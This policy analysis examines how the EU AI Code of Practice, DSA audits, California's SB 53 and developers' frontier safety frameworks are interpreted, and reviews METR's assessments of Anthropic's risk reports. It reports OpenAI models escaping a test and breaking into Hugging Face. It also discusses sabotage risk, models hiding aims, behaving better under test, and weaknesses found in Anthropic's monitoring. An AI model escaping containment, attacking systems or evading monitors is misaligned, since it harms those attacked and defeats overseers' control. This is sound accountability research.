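A signatory must write a safety framework that sets measurable tiers of risk, defined largely by what a model can do. In the framework, the signatory must describe the safeguards it will need at each tier, estimate when it might reach the next tier, and state who is responsible for managing the risks. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and review the framework at least once a year.

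The signatory must also give the AI Office a model report, the European equivalent of a risk report, for each new model, normally by the time of release. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The signatory also describes its tests and safeguards and attaches or links to any available reports from outside evaluators. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one on time.

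The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A regulator with the full documents is better placed than a reader of a redacted Californian framework, but in Europe other reviewers depend more on what the developer or the AI Office chooses to disclose.

### When outside evaluators are compulsory

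The Code requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff. There are two exemptions:

- **A similarly safe or safer model.** The developer can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if the new model is no more dangerous in that respect than an older one whose risks are already acceptable. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or predate the Code, and the developer must know enough about both to compare them.
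- **No suitable evaluator.** The developer can proceed without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption saves evaluators from retesting minor updates, but the developer makes the initial comparison. The second is a reasonable response to a shortage of evaluators, though a developer could make the shortage worse by offering a short contract, poor access or little money. The AI Office can guard against this by asking who applied and why the developer turned them down.

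To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The requirements do not specify how many years of experience are enough, or whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer is independent.

In July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. It published its response to their comments in October, with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office expects evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office warns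 that its views may change as the field develops. These requirements are separate from those for experts the Commission appoints itself, so an evaluator might qualify for one kind of work but not the other. The AI Office also sought advice on embedded evaluations in a further workshop, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, so that the evaluators can look for dangers that earlier tests missed. But the Code does not require any of them to give an opinion on whether the developer followed its framework, so the AI Office has to decide that.

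### Who signed, and what signing does

The first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A year later the Commission said that "most of the relevant providers" had signed the Code and were implementing it.

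Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers have to comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Meta, which hasn't signed, has the same duties under Article 55 as any other developer of a model with systemic risk, and has to show that it meets them in some other adequate way. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to it. The Commission may also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign can expect more questions about how it complies.

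Signing the Code is voluntary and does not give a developer immunity or a formal presumption of compliance with the act. A developer will get that presumption by following a European technical standard, once one exists. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically breach the act, but it loses the simplest way of showing that it complied, which makes the Code fairly hard to ignore after signing.

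### How guidance gives short rules a meaning

The Commission has also published guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models. According to EUbusiness's summary, they explain what makes a company a "provider", what counts as "placing on the market", and what adhering to the Code implies. Together, the guidelines and the Code answer some of the questions that American law leaves to a developer and its auditor.

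| Words in the act | Reading in the Code or guidelines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Placing on the market" | Includes access through a software interface, a chatbot or a download, and some internal uses | Which internal uses are important enough to count |
| "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Identify risks, set measurable tiers, compare the model with them and leave a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |
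| Evaluation reflecting "the state of the art" | Tests by the developer and, usually, by qualified outside evaluators | How much testing is enough, and who is qualified |
| Reporting "without undue delay" | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer knew enough for the time to start |
| "Adequate" cybersecurity | A stated security goal that names the attackers the developer must withstand | Whether that goal is ambitious enough |

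In the invented example, the developer gave twenty business customers early access and argued that this was not a "release". European law is clearer about its equivalent term, "making available on the market", which means supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If some of the customers were in the EU, early access would probably count, so the developer would have owed the AI Office a model report before the public had access to the model.

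The Code cannot settle "tried and failed" in the same way, because those words come from the developer's own framework. It also leaves the most important judgement, whether a risk is acceptable, largely to the developer, which sets its own tiers. Unlike under American law, a regulator receives the developer's reasoning and can object to it.

Even the Code has needed interpretation. Its eighth commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and the commitment's first measure divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) aims to establish how developers should interpret that commitment. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule, and compares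 the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

A checklist is close to what a reviewer needs, because it can supply criteria before anyone gathers evidence. But the checklist is an interpretation of a Code, which is itself an interpretation of an act, and either can introduce a reading that the law does not support. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. Having the AI Office both explain and enforce the rules also carries some risk. A developer that follows the Office's reading is fairly safe from enforcement by the Office, but the public has no assurance that this reading is strict enough.

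### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires outside audits in another field. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the act, which range from handling complaints to reducing systemic risks such as harm to public health or elections.

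The DSA bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The auditor also may not sell the platform such services in the 12 months after the audit, audit it under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, or charge a fee that depends on the result. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics, warned in 2021 that auditors could become dependent on their clients if a few very large companies paid for the audits. The act's limits address part of this problem, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

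The audits began before anyone had settled the criteria. The largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023, but the Commission did not adopt its detailed audit rules until that October. Those rules cover procedure, including the level of assurance, but not what every duty requires in practice. Under the DSA, for instance, platforms must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks.

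Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who has reservations about a benchmark can say so and still reach the conclusion "positive with comments". If one platform defines "timely" as 24 hours and another as seven days, and each meets its own target, their auditors could pass both on the same article. A reader who compared only the results would think the platforms had performed equally well. Readers need to see the benchmarks beside the results to make a meaningful comparison.

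The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors found that platforms complied with many of their duties, but several of the largest platforms received negative conclusions on some. A negative conclusion on even one duty makes the overall opinion negative. This prevents a platform from offsetting a serious failure with many minor successes, but it makes the overall opinion a poor guide to how well the platform did. An auditor in Illinois will face the opposite problem with "substantially complied", which allows some failures without a stated limit.

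The DSA handles the response to an audit better. A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it has done instead. It must publish both the audit and its reply. A similar duty to reply would make evaluators' findings about AI models harder to ignore.

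The audits also do not bind the Commission. It opened its first formal DSA investigation, into X, in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened another investigation of X the following month, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. That investigation concerns Grok, an AI tool. A favourable audit gives a platform limited protection, because the Commission could later reject the benchmark that the auditor accepted.

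The comparison between auditing large platforms and auditing frontier AI developers has limits. A large platform makes millions of decisions about content, and an auditor can estimate from a sample how often it missed its own deadline. A frontier developer may make only a handful of major release decisions in a year, so an auditor has to examine each one closely, and a single bad decision could matter more than all the others. Users and researchers can also see much of what a platform does, whereas a developer's most capable model may never leave the company.

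The pace of change also differs. A platform's complaint system may stay much the same from one audit to the next, but a developer can release several models in that time, so a yearly opinion could be out of date by the time it is read. The AI Office's model reports suit this pace better because they arrive with each release.

The lesson about benchmarks still applies, particularly in Illinois, where the developer's framework will serve the same purpose as the platform's benchmarks under the DSA. The auditor will need to say whether the framework was good enough as well as whether the developer met it.

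## How the same rule can be read in different ways

An auditor must decide what a framework's wording requires before judging whether the developer met it. Suppose a rule requires a new risk assessment for each "substantially modified" model. In one year, a developer ships six updates to a model and assesses only the third. It also runs the same test of dangerous hacking ability on every version, scored out of 100. The model scored 30 before the first update.

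| Update | What changed | Score | Gain | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to a web browser | 42 | 12 | No |
| 2 | New interface | 42 | 0 | No |
| 3 | New training run | 62 | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | More computing time for each answer | 71 | 9 | No |
| 5 | Faster replies | 72 | 1 | No |
| 6 | Better software for planning long tasks | 78 | 6 | No |

The same facts give different compliance figures depending on what counts as a substantial modification. If only a new training run counts, one assessment was due and the developer completed it, so its compliance is 1 of 1. If any marked gain on the danger test counts, and five points is a marked gain, assessments were due for updates 1, 3, 4 and 6, so its compliance is 1 of 4.

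Reviewers who prefer the second reading can still disagree. With a bar of ten points, only updates 1 and 3 need an assessment, and compliance is 1 of 2. But if the developer must compare each version with the last one that needed an assessment, instead of the version just before it, the gains from updates 4 and 5 add up to ten points. Update 5 then needs an assessment too, and compliance is 1 of 3.

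Both main readings are reasonable. A reviewer can easily check whether the developer retrained the model, and the developer can plan for it. But 28 of the 48 points the model gained came from updates that involved no training. Measuring the model's gains tracks the danger more closely, though the result depends on which test the developer uses and how hard it tries to score well.

The invented rule resembles one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act does not define that phrase, but requires the developer to describe in its own framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so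 three missing assessments could cost a developer $3 million under one reading and nothing under the other.

### Words of degree

"Material", like "substantially", is a word of degree. SB 53 uses "material" or "materially" to describe risks, contributions to harm, false statements and changes to a framework, but defines neither word. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If a developer changed "outside specialists" to "qualified specialists", as in the earlier invented example, it might call the change a clarification, while a reviewer might call it material.

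OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passages are about updates to its model reports. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update a report if the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", and it gives three examples: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The first two examples use "materially" again without explaining it. A Californian reviewer would have to decide whether these passages answer the state's question at all and, if so, how large a change must be to count as material.

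### Thresholds without an agreed measurement

A rule that includes a number can still be read in different ways if nobody agrees how to measure the quantity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model meets it if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. The second condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities.

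Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years in one would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. But this example measures what goes into a model, while the threshold concerns what models can do, which has no agreed unit. Two reviewers using different sets of tests could find that progress had sped up by factors of 1.6 and 2.2, and so disagree about whether it had doubled.

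The normal rate is also hard to establish. Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen, "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. Once most researchers use AI every day, nobody can observe how fast they would have worked without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are easier to measure.

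A public dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking arose in July 2026, after two of the company's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches this threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several specialists who thought the models had crossed it. One of them, Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" supported this view.

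A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Johnston conceded that the quoted phrase left OpenAI room to argue that the models had not reached the threshold. They had exploited unknown flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

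That argument would not settle the matter, because a model can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Reviewers would then have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding that a model has it, so a framework also needs to specify which of the two triggers the developer's commitments.

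### Best practices that nobody has listed

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but there is no official list of them. A developer could say that nothing qualifies until a standards body publishes it, while a reviewer could say that the phrase covers whatever the leading companies already do. They might also disagree about how many companies must follow a practice for it to count as a consensus, and whether a practice that everyone follows is the best one or only the cheapest.

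In its governance framework, OpenAI names two existing standards for managing AI risk and says it also draws on "industry best practices", but doesn't specify which. When Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53, it argued for flexible standards that can adapt "as consensus best practices emerge". That wording suggests that, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic thought much of the consensus had yet to form.

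### Decisions left to the developer

Some clauses make compliance depend on the developer's own judgement. OpenAI's governance framework states that the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If OpenAI considered the evidence and made a judgement, a reviewer who would have decided differently cannot call the decision a breach. The reviewer can check only the procedure, for example whether the decision-makers had seen the worst test results.

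Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This could mean sufficient in OpenAI's opinion or sufficient in fact. On the second reading, a reviewer could find a breach even if OpenAI sincerely thought its safeguards were good enough.

The word "may" leaves a reviewer with almost nothing to check. OpenAI's governance framework states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI would comply whether it consulted fifty experts or none.

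### A condition missing from the text

A developer can also write a rule more broadly than it intended. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

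OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that any internal use of such a model requires the safeguards. OpenAI meant to require them only when the hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company promised to clarify this in later versions.

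The system card provides evidence that the choice of reading mattered. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI probably broke the rule if High hacking ability alone triggered it, but complied if long-range autonomy was also necessary and the model lacked that autonomy.

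But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The American government centre that tested the model found it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to claim confidently that the model could not work alone for long periods, though it does not prove that it could. Settling what the rule meant would therefore still have left a dispute about whether its condition applied.

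Critics disputed that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A reviewer should give OpenAI's stated intention some weight, because a developer knows best what it meant to write. But the intention should carry less weight than if OpenAI had corrected the framework before the release. Outsiders can rely only on what a developer has published, and OpenAI didn't publish its explanation until it released the model, so no one could object beforehand.

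By July, the disagreement over wording mattered less. The models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and that the safeguards were therefore required even under OpenAI's reading of the rule.

### Rules that change before the review

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force at the start of 2026, and five more versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July. A reviewer covering the whole year would have to work with at least six texts. Anthropic lists them with their dates and, for most, a marked-up copy showing the changes, so it is easy to find the version in force on a particular day. Choosing the right version is harder if a developer trains a model under one, tests it under the next and releases it under a third. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons,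 so a test result from early May could have a different significance by June.

xAI provides a sharper example. Its draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. A reviewer who applied the draft would find that the model had crossed a threshold, while one who applied the final text would find no such threshold to cross.

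Sometimes the binding document changes. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under Californian law. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework, which it designates as its framework under California's SB 53. In July, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The governance framework describes the same extreme hacking ability as the Preparedness Framework but does not repeat the promise to halt development. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels.

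A reviewer checking whether OpenAI kept its word in July would therefore have to examine the promise to halt, but a reviewer checking whether OpenAI obeyed SB 53 might not. This is also open to argument, because OpenAI wrote in the governance framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

### One word with two legal meanings

Before California passed SB 53, it already had a law that used the term "substantial modification". That law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data before they release a new system or a substantial modification of one. It concerns data, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so the same update could be substantial under one law and not the other. Training a model on a large new library of novels would change its data a great deal but barely affect how dangerous it is. Giving it a web browser could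 make it much more dangerous while barely changing its data. A developer that used one internal definition for both laws would probably misapply one of them.

"Catastrophic risk" also has more than one meaning. Under SB 53, a risk can qualify if the incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic's policy uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to its separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 60 people would count under SB 53 but probably not under the policy. A statement that catastrophic risk is low could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

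OpenAI's governance framework has the opposite problem. It uses one word, "systemic", for both the catastrophic risks in Californian law and the systemic risks in European law. It also gives the example of an incident with more than 50 "fatalities", but Californian law counts serious injuries too. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet the statute's test without fitting the example. OpenAI introduces the example with "including", so the framework doesn't exclude such attacks, but an auditor who took criteria from it without checking the law could miss them.

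Different professions can also read the same word in a law differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois requires auditors to assess "internal controls" without fully defining them. Accountants use the term for procedures such as approvals and record-keeping. AI researchers often use "control" for technical measures that stop a model from causing harm even if it tries to. The act's reference to the appointment of senior staff suggests the accountants' meaning, but a team that includes both professions should agree on the meaning before starting the audit.

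### What twelve frameworks commit their developers to

Vague clauses are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, is by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas, from 0% (no mention) to 100%. They gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed all the scores, and the team published its reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780.

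Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
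| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The frameworks were weak on the points a compliance reviewer needs most. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

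Two developers changed their frameworks while the researchers were working, and some commitments became weaker.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | The safety argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
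| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside teams test the safeguards | No such commitment |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" law enforcement |

Some of these changes may reflect what the companies had learned, and their internal practice may not have changed. But without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether a company had corrected a rule or weakened it. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did, and it published a long explanation. Readers who disagreed with the decision could still see that Anthropic had made it and why.

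The study's main limitation is that it scores developers' documents, which don't show what developers do in practice. A developer would score well for a detailed framework even if it ignored it, and badly for a short one even if its staff were careful. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without publishing the summary of test results that its framework had led readers to expect. The study also gives a developer credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to be useful.

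The scores depend on interpretation. The researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree about whether an ambiguous passage meets a criterion, or whether it deserves 25% or 50%. They rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it considered more than frameworks. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced. The scores are therefore a rough guide, but readers can check the quotations and changes of wording.

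### Is vagueness a fault?

Developers argue that rules for a fast-moving science must leave room for judgement. Anthropic's policy says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) attributes the policy's third version partly to lessons from more than two years of using the earlier versions.

OpenAI's changes to its hacking tests support this argument. It introduced a simulated network for testing in April 2025, reworked its set of hacking puzzles in July, and added network scenarios in August, November and the following February. A framework that specified the tests as they stood in April would soon have required outdated ones.

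But much of the vagueness has little to do with science. A developer can state today who decides on a release, whether early access counts as one, and how soon it will notify the authorities. A company that copied the best governance provisions would score 75%, the highest such figure in the table, but the median score is only 20%, so many companies have not adopted promises that others already make. The rapid advance of AI did not require Google DeepMind to remove the names of its three councils. The state of the science is a more convincing excuse for vagueness in risk analysis, where even copying the best provisions would earn only 39%. Anthropic also admits that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

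Critics reply that nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise if nothing would count as breaking it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the newsletter Model Republic argues that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model, and cites OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex as an example. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

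The critics are right about "may", but OpenAI would clearly break its promise to have risks "sufficiently minimized" if it released a dangerous model with no safeguards. A reviewer can also check whether a developer described its decisions honestly, even if the framework left those decisions open. Similarly, the SaferAI researchers gave some credit for outside audits because an auditor can verify what a company does even when its public commitments are weak.

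Precise wording has its own problems. The words "of all severity levels" gave OpenAI more room to dispute whether its models had crossed the Critical threshold. A developer can also set an exact threshold too high, or delete it, as Google DeepMind deleted its "2x". SB 53 may encourage developers to avoid exact thresholds, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks and their lawyers will see less risk in "as appropriate" than in a number.

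The SaferAI researchers distinguish two uses of a framework, which explains much of the disagreement. A framework used as an internal guide helps staff develop their methods, so it can leave questions open and change often. A framework used for accountability lets outsiders predict what a company will do and check whether it did it. The researchers concluded that current frameworks suit the first use better, but did not say which use they should serve. California had already chosen accountability for large developers by attaching penalties to the text, and Illinois did the same in July 2026. When the law enforces a framework, a vague clause is a fault if the developer could have been specific when writing it.

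Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their voluntary policy. This could let them experiment in the voluntary document and make firm promises in the legal one. But OpenAI put its most demanding promise, to halt development at the Critical level, in the voluntary document.

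## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the best-documented series of outside reviews of a frontier developer. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about how much risk the models posed, but it often disagreed about whether Anthropic's evidence justified that conclusion. In the last review, METR also questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in the company's policy.

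### A trial run in October 2025

The first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for the written argument that Anthropic's policy at the time promised once a model crossed a capability threshold that none had yet reached. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the work began, posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage. It did not claim that this risk met any preset level, so METR had no rule to apply and could judge only the argument.

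Anthropic considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions inside a government. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable when working without help on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that their judgement would depend on. They also asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

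METR assessed 16 claims for the quality of the reasoning and the information behind them. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found no "critical" faults, its term for those bad enough to make it reject the main conclusion.

METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory have a bad aim that never became obvious in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had relied partly on the reasoning that its models write out as they work, where a bad aim ought to show. METR considered a hidden aim unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence. Anthropic had also treated the model's weakness against trick instructions as evidence that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR rejected this evidence almost entirely because it saw little connection between the two.

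METR also objected to the wording of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, because Anthropic did not make clear how complex the tasks had to be. METR suggested defining them by length.

Exchanging drafts resolved many issues. An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, but did not disclose the estimate itself.

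Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR, but they did not endorse every concern and thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They also wrote that the exercise led them to revise their account of the dangers and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made nearly the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It said the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) received a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one. It also used the model's system card, outside research and its own tests, including an estimate of the length of software task the model could complete.

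METR again agreed with the conclusion, but doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which is the chance that the tests would detect bad behaviour if it were there. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more that nobody had found. Anthropic could accept every missed case and still think its tests good enough, because how much those cases reveal about the rest of the model's behaviour is a matter of judgement.

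METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to count this as evidence, but it is available only after a release, so no reviewer could have used it to decide whether the release was safe.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. It advised readers to rely on the first, which covered the report as METR had first received it. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got right before a reviewer objected. Later that month, METR reported in its *Updates* on a separate exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A reviewer who only read Anthropic's account of the monitoring would probably not have found them.

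### The staff survey in May 2026

Anthropic's sabotage reports covered one danger, but the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covered several, including the danger that models would automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

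METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing, the choice of answers and the way Anthropic had counted them.

Sample size matters because a small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose Anthropic had asked 20 randomly chosen researchers whether the model could do their job, and all of them said no. If 14% of all researchers would have said yes, a sample of 20 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The result would therefore be compatible with about one researcher in seven thinking the model could do their job.

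The only possible answers, "yes" and "no", were also too coarse, because a researcher whose work had become 10% faster would give the same answer as one whose work had become twice as fast. People may also respond differently when asked whether a model could "replace" them than when asked how long their last project would have taken without it.

A larger survey with better questions could still give misleading results. METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers, which match reality on average, from similar surveys. If most staff overestimate how much a model helps them, or most underestimate it, surveying a thousand of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

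Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. In the invented survey, this would turn 19 answers of "no" and one blank into 20 answers of "no". Correcting the miscount would make only a small difference, since the share of researchers who might disagree could be 15% instead of 14%. But the person who did not answer might have said yes, and METR considered the miscount a significant fault.

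METR's more fundamental objection to the argument was that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research and had missed the possibility that models would greatly accelerate AI research before they could do all of it. For example, Anthropic's argument would not cover a model that couldn't finish any research by itself but made every researcher twice as fast, even though that model would still add to the danger.

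METR would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations since the release indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields. The lack of public reports is informative only when many outsiders use a model, so this reason would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

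METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR still held that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

For a compliance reviewer, the effect of METR's finding would depend on what the law required. It would support Anthropic if the law required the risk to be very low, but count against Anthropic if the law required the developer to show that the risk was very low. A summary stating only that METR agreed with Anthropic would hide this difference.

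### The misalignment section in October 2026

Anthropic published its next general report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it did not plan to release.

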